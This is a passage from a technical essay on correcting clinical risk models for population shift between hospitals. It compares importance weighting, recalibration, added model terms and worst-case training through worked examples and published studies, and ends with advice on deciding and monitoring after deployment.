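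This happens when a model can classify all its training examples correctly. Errors on one class then no longer have to be traded for errors on the other. For an example that the model classifies correctly and confidently, the logistic loss is about e^(−cm), where m is the example's distance from the boundary between the classes and c is the overall size of the coefficients. A weight of w changes the loss to

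w × e^(−cm) = e^(−(cm − ln w))

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as reducing cm by ln 9, or 2.2. This is a large change if cm is 4 but negligible if cm is 100. Once the model separates the classes, it can always lower the loss by making c larger, so the weights matter less and less as training continues. The boundary ends up depending on where the nearest examples are, not on the weights.

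Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large coefficients restored some of the weights' effect, as expected from the formula. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training data changed the predictions, although reducing that class's weight did not. The weights' effect faded slowly, and a language model usually trained for three or four passes through the data needed more than 100 before its results settled.

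Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), they found that weights can still affect accuracy on new data when training stops after a limited number of steps.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) blames the loss function instead of the size of the network. If the loss falls as 1/(cm)^k, where k is a constant, then

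w / (cm)^k = 1 / (cm / w^(1/k))^k

With k = 2, a weight of 9 has the same effect as moving the example to a third of its distance from the boundary. This stays true however large c becomes. In experiments with neural networks, losses of this type made weighting effective again.

Most clinical risk models don't have this problem. Patients with the same measurements often have different outcomes, so a logistic regression with ten predictors and thousands of patients can't classify them all correctly. But Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the weights fade in a logistic regression on an artificial dataset with two perfectly separable classes. A study with many predictors and very few events could have the same problem, which is another reason to use a penalty. This fading probably doesn't explain the sepsis results, because the weights clearly changed the neural network's Brier score.

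### Adding older data to a small local sample

A hospital may have outcomes for too few of its own patients to fit a model. It can then add source patients and give less weight to those who don't resemble its own. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tested this on a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients. They used logistic regression with seven predictors, including age and kidney function, to predict cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge, which happened to only 351 of the patients.

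The researchers made the source and target populations differ in age. In one comparison, the source patients were aged 18 to 80 and the target patients 57 to 103. The researchers fitted a model to both groups, giving each target patient a weight of 1 and each source patient a weight of at most 1. They compared it with a model fitted to the target patients alone and one fitted to all patients with equal weights. They judged the models mainly by the calibration slope, which should be 1, after correcting it for testing the models on the same patients used to fit them.

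With 20,000 target patients (about 42 events at the registry's average rate), the weighted model had a slope of 0.98, the best of the three. With 73,660 target patients, the model fitted to them alone had a slightly better slope, 0.95 compared with 0.92. The source data therefore helped only with the smaller target sample.

In another comparison, every source patient was over 75 and every target patient was 75 or younger. Because the ages did not overlap, the source patients received weights close to zero, and the weighted model was the same as the one fitted to the target patients alone. Both models had a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 target patients and 0.94 with 67,678.

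Elayan and colleagues recommend always using their method, because it also did well when they introduced no shift. This advice may be sound for a hospital that has its own outcome data, because the method never counts a source patient more than once and so avoids the large weights that cause most of the random error. Full weighting may not be as safe for a hospital without outcome data, since Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be unstable in finite samples.

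### Psychiatric readmission at four Boston hospitals

In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025), Ren, Yoon and colleagues tested weighting between real hospitals. They used records of 52,237 psychiatric stays at four hospitals in the same Boston group to predict whether the patient would return within 30 days. The predictors were age, sex, race, length of stay and four kinds of diagnosis. They fitted a logistic regression and a random forest at each hospital, using samples of equal size, and repeated this 100 times.

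Models that predicted readmission had an average F1-score of 0.661 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 at the other hospitals. The F1-score combines the share of readmissions that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers then used a logistic classifier to reweight each hospital's patients to resemble those of each of the other hospitals. Almost none of the results improved substantially, and some became worse.

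Ren and colleagues conclude that covariate shift explains little of the loss, and the coefficients seem to support this. Ten extra days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital but 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's Hospital. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General and slightly higher odds at McLean, a specialist psychiatric hospital. Readmission rates also varied, from 21% to 43%.

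However, different coefficients don't prove a concept shift, because misspecification can also cause them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the relation between length of stay and readmission may be U-shaped at Massachusetts General. A random forest can represent that shape, and the one fitted at McLean had nearly the same AUROC at Massachusetts General as the hospital's own forest, which had 0.736. At least between these two hospitals, a flexible model transferred well without reweighting.

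The weights may also have been poor. Length of stay had a standard deviation of 50 days at McLean and 16 days at Massachusetts General, while the averages were only about three days apart. A logistic classifier with a straight-line effect for length of stay can't correct such a difference in spread. Reweighting also had little accuracy to recover, since even the local models had an AUROC of 0.6 or less at three of the four hospitals.

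### Cancer recurrence at six surgical centres

The developer of a model often doesn't know where people will use it. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, from April 2026, tests weights that make the source patients resemble a broad population described in a published meta-analysis. The patients had surgery at six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The researchers analysed patients who had only surgery separately from those who also had chemotherapy, which gave ten cohorts of 70 to 1,058 patients.

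Among patients who had only surgery, 22% at Johns Hopkins were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with 62% in Graz. An unweighted model from Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points at two centres with similarly high recurrence, but nearly 35 points in Graz.

To calculate the weights, the researchers divided each cohort into eight groups by predicted risk. They gave more weight to the groups that should be more common in the broad population, judging by the average and spread of recurrence in the meta-analysis. The weights improved average calibration at the other centres for three of the five surgery-only cohorts and four of the five chemotherapy cohorts. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50% and were largest where the unweighted model had been worst. The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed.

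If weighting made no difference, at least seven of ten cohorts would improve by chance about 17% of the time. A separate test that pooled the patients from all the other centres gave stronger evidence of a benefit (p = 0.037). These results are for tree-based models, so they don't show how weighting would affect a linear model.

The improvement looks more like a correction for an imperfect model fitted to a small sample than a correction for concept shift, which the researchers believe was the weights' main effect. The weights are based on predicted risk, which depends only on the predictors, so two patients with the same predictors get the same weight whatever their outcomes. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, such weights would leave every prediction unchanged. They can change a tree's predictions because each branch averages the outcomes of a broad group of patients, and the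 weights alter the mix within that group.

### Drug compounds

McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016), in *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, tested weighting on molecules. Drug companies often fit a model to one family of compounds and then need predictions for a new family. The researchers used five of their company's datasets on properties such as solubility and heart toxicity. They fitted a logistic regression to the oldest 75% of compounds and tested it on the rest. Weighting produced no statistically clear improvement on any of the five datasets.

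The researchers repeated the test on a public dataset of more than 7,000 measurements of how well compounds block an enzyme. They used an algorithm to sort the compounds into two clusters by structure, then fitted the model to one cluster and tested it on the other. Accuracy was 82.95% with weights and 82.73% without, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

A concept shift is an unlikely explanation for the second result, because the clusters depended only on the compounds' structure, which was included in the model's input. Poor overlap is more likely, since a classifier could identify a compound's cluster with 90% accuracy. The researchers took this accuracy as a sign that the data suited the method, but it also means that few compounds in one cluster resembled those in the other. The model may also have had little approximation error to begin with. Its input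 for each compound was a fingerprint, a long list of structural features, and a linear model with that many predictors can be quite flexible.

### Where the studies agree

The experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Weighting improved a simple model in both UK Biobank and the sepsis study, where the researchers had divided people by a predictor that the model used. The Swedish result is similar, although weighting helped only while local data were scarce. The drug study's clusters are the exception, probably for the reasons just given. Similar patients at different real hospitals do not necessarily have the same risk, and the psychiatric study found no useful gain from weighting between hospitals.

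Some of the disagreement also comes from what the researchers measured. In the age example, weighting brings the predicted risk for the oldest patients much closer to their actual risk, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged because the weighted and unweighted lines rank the age groups in the same order. Researchers who measured only the AUROC would therefore see no benefit from weighting.

The same pattern appears in real data. In the sepsis study, weighting closed more of the gap in the Brier score than in the AUROC for logistic regression, and in the surgical study it improved calibration but not ranking. The psychiatric study measured only AUROC and an F1-score at a threshold chosen from the same ROC curve, so it could have missed an improvement in calibration. However, a real difference in risk between the hospitals would have limited any improvement.

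There is still little evidence. Ploddi and colleagues searched for methods that help a clinical model work in new populations and found only 18 relevant papers published up to August 2023. The main weighting studies they describe are the sepsis study, the paper by Dockès and colleagues, and the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues. The two later hospital studies include real differences between patients, but neither reports how weighting affects the calibration of a logistic regression.

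Dockès and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a model on target patients also test a version that ignores the shift. This comparison is especially important for a flexible model, which may well do better without weights. For a simple model, the comparison should include the calibration slope or Brier score, since most of the benefit of weighting is likely to appear there.

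## When to recalibrate, add terms or change the model instead

Reweighting can't make a straight line fit a curve. In the three-age-group example, even the best line for the target population has a mean squared gap of 0.0018 from the true risks. Depending on what data it has, a hospital may do better to recalibrate the model or add a term to it.

### What weights leave undone

Weighting can make predictions worse for patients who are rare in the target population. The youngest group's true risk is 10%, but the fully weighted line predicts 0.9%, while the unweighted line predicts 8.2%. Among 1,000 target patients, 100 are in this group and about ten of them will have the outcome, but the fully weighted line predicts one. If the hospital used that line and sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, it would send home the whole group. Milder weights cause a smaller error for this group.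 With square-root weights, its predicted risk is 5.3%.

Dockès and colleagues warn that a model may predict less well for groups that are rare in the source, which leads to uneven care. They partly blame clinical researchers' habit of recruiting very similar participants, which makes a treatment effect easier to detect but doesn't provide the varied sample a prediction model needs. Weights can't help with kinds of patient that are missing from the source.

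Under concept shift, weighting can increase the error. Suppose the target hospital has a treatment that halves everyone's risk, so the true average there is 13.5% instead of 27%. The unweighted line predicts 24.1% on average. Full weighting raises this to 27% and nearly doubles the mean squared gap, from 0.012 to 0.023.

### Four remedies on the same example

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's predicted risks with outcomes from the target population. The simplest version corrects the average level, by adding the same amount to every patient's risk or log odds. Logistic recalibration also corrects the slope, which makes the predictions more or less extreme:

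new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The table applies both versions to the straight line from the age example, on the risk scale, and compares them with weighting and adding a squared term. The comparison assumes unlimited data.

| Remedy | Needed from the target | Predicted risks | Gap in source | Gap in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 8.2%, 19.5%, 30.9% | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| Full weighting | predictors | 0.9%, 19.5%, 38.2% | 0.0050 | 0.0018 |
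| Correct the average level | outcomes | 11.1%, 22.5%, 33.8% | 0.0027 | 0.0041 |
| Refit level and slope | predictors and outcomes | 0.9%, 19.5%, 38.2% | 0.0050 | 0.0018 |
| Add a squared term | nothing | 10%, 15%, 40% | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the level adds 2.9 points to everyone's predicted risk. This makes the average right and improves the oldest patients' predictions, but it moves the middle group's prediction further from its true risk of 15%. Refitting both level and slope gives the same line as full weighting, because with one predictor it can produce any straight line. With several predictors, it multiplies all the coefficients by the same number, so unlike weighting, it can't change how much one predictor counts relative to another.

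Recalibration needs outcomes from the target population, and a small sample may not help. If the hospital refits the level and slope on 100 of its patients, random error brings the gap to about 0.0052, slightly worse than leaving the line unchanged. With 200 patients the gap is 0.0035, and with 500 it is 0.0025. Correcting only the level takes about 220 patients to do as well as no correction, because it can reduce the gap less.

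Adding a squared term, which gives 0.10 − 0.05x + 0.10x², is the only remedy here that works at both hospitals, though the source must include some of the oldest patients. With 200 source patients, the quadratic model's gap in the target, including random error, is 0.0067, about the same as the 0.0069 for the best weighted line in the earlier table. With 1,000 source patients, the gap is 0.0013, compared with 0.0030 for the best weighted line. Real curves are rarely exactly quadratic, so some approximation error would remain.

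Recalibration also can't separate patients who have the same predicted risk. If a model that ignores menopause predicts a 20% risk for two women whose true risks are 10% and 30%, any recalibration will give both women the same new value. Ebrahim likewise writes that recalibration can't repair missed interactions.

### Recalibration on real patients

Ebrahim's October 2026 study includes two real population changes in which event rates differed greatly. In the International Stroke Trial, he fitted models to British patients, of whom 80% were dead or dependent on others after six months, and tested them on patients from other countries, of whom 55% were. In sepsis records, he fitted models to admissions that did not meet the Sepsis-3 definition (4.9% died) and tested them on admissions that did (19% died).

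Every model lost calibration after the change, regardless of how many patients it was fitted on. The predicted odds were typically 3 to 4.5 times too high for the stroke patients and 3.3 to 4.5 times too low for the sepsis patients. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected this, reducing the average calibration error from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3 for stroke and from 12–14 to 2.5–3.3 for sepsis. Recalibration on 100 patients helped less.

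Most of the error was probably in the overall level of the predictions. The Bayes formula for label shift, which needs only the two event rates, would have lowered the stroke patients' log odds by 1.2 and raised the sepsis patients' by 1.5, close to the errors Ebrahim measured. But across all the real outcomes he studied, a test still detected miscalibration in 37% to 100% of repeated samples after recalibration. Ebrahim calls these results exploratory because he had to depart from his registered plan for the real data.

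Recalibration can do harm when there is little to correct, as in his simulation, where the local and source patients came from the same population. When models were fitted to 500 patients, every form of recalibration on 100 others made calibration worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 local patients still added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error to most models fitted to 3,000. Isotonic regression did worst. It allows any rising relation between old and new risks, so it fits more of the noise.

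Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients when the source sample is small or the population differs, and no recalibration when a large source sample comes from the same population. The number of events is probably a better guide to the sample needed than the number of patients. His 500 local patients would have included about 275 bad outcomes for stroke or 95 deaths for sepsis. At an event rate of 3%, 500 patients would have about 15 events, and the 95% interval for the expected number would be 8 to 25, so even the average risk would be uncertain.

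### The argument for finding the cause first

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a commentary in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, argues against adjusting a model before anyone knows why its predictions are wrong. It gives the example of a hypothetical cancer recurrence model, developed at Hospital A, that predicts badly at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, a model recalibrated for Hospital B will be worse than the original in most other places. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

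In one of their real examples, a model for prostate biopsies, family history had a larger coefficient in clinical records than in research data. Research staff had asked every participant about relatives with cancer, but doctors tended to record only striking cases, such as a close relative with aggressive cancer at a young age. Anyone who knows this can choose the right version of the model for a new clinic without collecting more data.

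Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital could recalibrate for itself. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

They accept recalibration once someone has investigated the cause. The age example supports their view. A hospital that refitted the level and slope would get a better line for its own patients, but might never learn that a squared term would have worked at both hospitals. However, an investigation can take months, and until it ends doctors must either use wrong risk estimates or stop using the model. If the predicted odds are four times too high, a provisional correction seems better than either, unless staff can fix the cause directly, as with a faulty data feed.

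### Training for the worst of several populations

A developer who publishes a model for any hospital to use has no single target population to weight towards. One option is to choose the model with the best worst-case result across a set of populations. For the source and target hospitals in the age example, that model is the line that predicts 6%, 21% and 36%. Its gap is 0.0024 at both hospitals, whereas each hospital would have a gap of 0.0018 with its own best line and 0.0050 with the other hospital's. To guard against every possible age mix, the developer would choose the line that predicts 5%, 20% and 35%, which is 5 percentage points off for every age group and so has a gap of 0.0025 in any population.

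These calculations use the true risks, which a developer wouldn't know. Minimising the worst Brier score instead would simply produce the target's own line, because older patients' outcomes are harder to predict and the target would have the worse score anyway. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) avoids much of this problem by maximising the smallest improvement over a constant prediction. For a predictor that varies equally in all populations, the improvement is proportional to

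2βb − β²

where b is the predictor's effect in a given population and β is the coefficient the developer chooses. If the effects are all positive, the best β is the smallest of them. If some are positive and others negative, the best β is zero, because any other value would do worse than a constant somewhere. In the Boston psychiatric data, longer stays went with lower odds of readmission at one hospital and higher odds at another, so a rule like this would drop length of stay. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) extends the approach to a new healthcare centre whose patients could be any mixture of those at existing centres.

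Anchor regression is a related method, which Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied to 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases. It minimises

Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ nₑ × (average error in database e)²

where the first sum is over patients, the second is over databases, and nₑ is the number of patients in database e. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression, and a larger γ makes the average errors more alike. In theory, this protects against new hospitals that differ from the existing ones in similar ways but by more. Londschien and colleagues found that the penalty improved predictions, mainly for the databases least like the rest. They contrast this with earlier work on intensive care data, in which many other methods of this kind hardly improved on simple baselines.

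The results for patient groups within a database are less encouraging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three American databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and several kinds of worst-case training, with groups defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat ordinary training for any group. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, whose average calibration error in predicting death was 0.65 percentage points with ordinary training, compared with 0.27 overall. Worst-case training across age groups made predictions of death worse, especially for younger patients.

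Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data on the groups with poor predictions, or less noisy data. Their candidate models included neural networks, which may have had little approximation error to shift between groups. A misspecified linear model might therefore benefit more from shifting this error.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) reports mixed results for a newer method. On one dataset, the method's C-index, a ranking measure similar to AUROC, was 0.546 in the worst group and 0.646 overall, compared with 0.474 and 0.597 for a standard neural network. On another, it ranked patients in the worst group better than the alternatives did, but its predictions were worse on average than those of standard models. If worst-case training worsens average performance too much, a developer can compromise between the two. *Distributionally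 Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) gives algorithms for linear models that range from minimizing the average loss to minimizing the loss in the worst group.

A developer with data from only one population has fewer options. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, consider a family of models whose best member is never wrong by more than ε. They prove that ordinary least squares can have a gap in the target of almost R × ε², where R is again the largest ratio of a group's share of the target to its share of the source. Their alternative compares each candidate model with every other one, using only the patients for whom the two clearly disagree, so small gains on common patients can't offset a candidate's large errors on rare ones.

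The resulting limit on the gap doesn't depend on R. But the main theorem allows errors of up to about 4ε, and so a gap of up to about 16ε². This improves on the ordinary limit only if some kind of patient is more than 16 times as common in the target as in the source.

### Weights that decorrelate the predictors

In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use weights differently, also without target data. They assume that the outcome depends on only some of the predictors, and that a linear model leaves out part of their effect, such as an interaction. A predictor with no effect of its own can then get a nonzero coefficient because it is correlated with the missing part. That coefficient improves predictions where the correlation holds and harms them where it doesn't. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019),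 which proposes a similar method, also attributes unstable predictions to correlated predictors.

Kuang and colleagues choose weights for the source patients that make the predictors as nearly uncorrelated as possible, by minimising

Σ (weighted covariance of xⱼ and xₖ)²

over all pairs of predictors, with limits on how uneven the weights can be. They then fit a weighted regression.

Such weights change the regression in the example of low blood pressure and fast breathing, even though both signs matter there. At the hospital where the signs tend to occur together, the weights are 0.25 for patients with both signs, 4 for those with one and 0.84 for those with neither. The regression then adds 8 percentage points for each sign instead of 18. This raises the gap at that hospital from 0.0028 to 0.0110, but lowers it from 0.0121 to 0.0018 at a hospital where 20% of patients have each sign and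 nobody has both.

Kuang and colleagues found the same trade-off. In simulations with 2,000 observations and ten predictors, their method had an average error of 0.473 across test populations, compared with 0.514 for ordinary regression, and its error varied much less between populations. Ordinary regression did better in populations similar to the source. The results were similar for a model of air pollution fitted to one American state and tested on ten. They tuned the method on data from four of those states, so the test states were not entirely unknown. They did not test it on medical data.

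Later papers describe the method's limits. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that decorrelation removes the irrelevant predictors if the weights are perfect, the data are unlimited and every combination of predictor values can occur in the source. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) warns that the method needs an enormous sample when the useful predictors are strongly correlated with one another, because the weights reduce the effective sample size too much. Even with the two signs, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 patients to about 550.

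Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, reduce this random error by averaging several sets of weights. They also criticise worst-case training as too pessimistic. Many clinical predictors are strongly correlated and there are often few events, so decorrelation seems a poor choice for most risk scores. If doctors can guess which interaction is missing, adding it to the model is simpler.

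### An order of decisions

A hospital should first check the overlap between its patients and those in the source data, because no later step can make up for patients missing from that data. It should not use the model for patients with no counterpart there until someone has collected their outcomes.

The next step is to check the model's form, which requires only source data. If the hospital also has its own patients' predictors, it can fit the model with and without weights. If the form is right, the coefficients should differ only by chance, but in the age example the slope changes from 11.4 to 18.6 points per age group. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) proposes a formal test that also needs no target outcomes. Passing it suggests that the model can withstand this particular change of population, but doesn't prove that the form is right.

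If the model's form is wrong and the source data have enough events, the analyst should add the missing curve or interaction and refit the model. In the age example, 200 source patients, or about 30 events, were enough for a model with the squared term to match the best weighted line. A model with ten predictors would need many more. If the simple model still does clearly worse than a flexible one on the target patients, the hospital should consider using the flexible one.

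If there are too few events to add terms, or the source records are unavailable, the choice depends on whether the hospital has outcomes for its own patients. If it has none, it should start collecting them. Mild weights on the source records are reasonable in the meantime if those records are available and the change is mostly a covariate shift.

A hospital that knows only its overall event rate can look for a published model from a similar population. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, a study of six surgical centres, compared models from centres with different recurrence rates. For every group of patients who had only surgery, the model from the centre with the most similar rate had the best or second-best calibration. But a well-calibrated model isn't always useful. A model from Graz was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave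 nearly everyone a risk between about 20% and 45%, and using it was hardly better than treating everybody.

When outcomes from the target population are available, the number of events determines how much to re-estimate. With a few dozen events, it is safer to correct only the average level, and only if the discrepancy is clearly larger than chance would explain. About 100 events should usually be enough to refit the slope as well. With several hundred, the hospital can re-estimate individual coefficients or fit its own model. These numbers are rough, and a large error justifies correction with fewer events than a small one does.

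Londschien and colleagues describe a similar progression as local data accumulate. At first the outside model works best unchanged, then refitting it on local patients works best, and eventually the outside data add nothing. They also cite Burger and colleagues, who found that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

### What to monitor after deployment

The hospital can monitor the model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. It should track missing values, sudden changes in a predictor's average, which might come from new units or equipment, and the share of patients whose values fall outside the range of the source data.

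Once outcomes arrive, the hospital should compare predicted and observed events within groups of patients as well as overall. In the age example, the unweighted line predicts an average risk of 24.1% in the target, where the true average is 27%. A standard test would need more than 1,600 patients to detect that difference 80% of the time. Among the oldest patients, the line predicts 30.9% and the true average is 40%. About 210 of these patients would be enough to detect that larger difference, and the hospital would see that many among its first 420 patients.

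Predictions for groups that are rare in the target population need to be checked separately, especially if the model is weighted. Among 500 target patients, about 50 are in the youngest group. The fully weighted line predicts 0.5 events for them, but about five would occur. AUROC is a poor way to detect errors like these, as the earlier age example showed.

Outcomes also change when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital offers a treatment to patients whose predicted risk is above 35%. The weighted line gives the oldest patients a risk of 38.2%, so they receive the treatment, and it halves their actual risk to 20%. The model will then seem to predict almost twice as many events as it should. If the hospital recalibrates, these patients' predicted risk will fall to about 20% and they will lose the treatment. Before changing the model, the hospital needs to record who received the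 treatment and estimate the risk without it.
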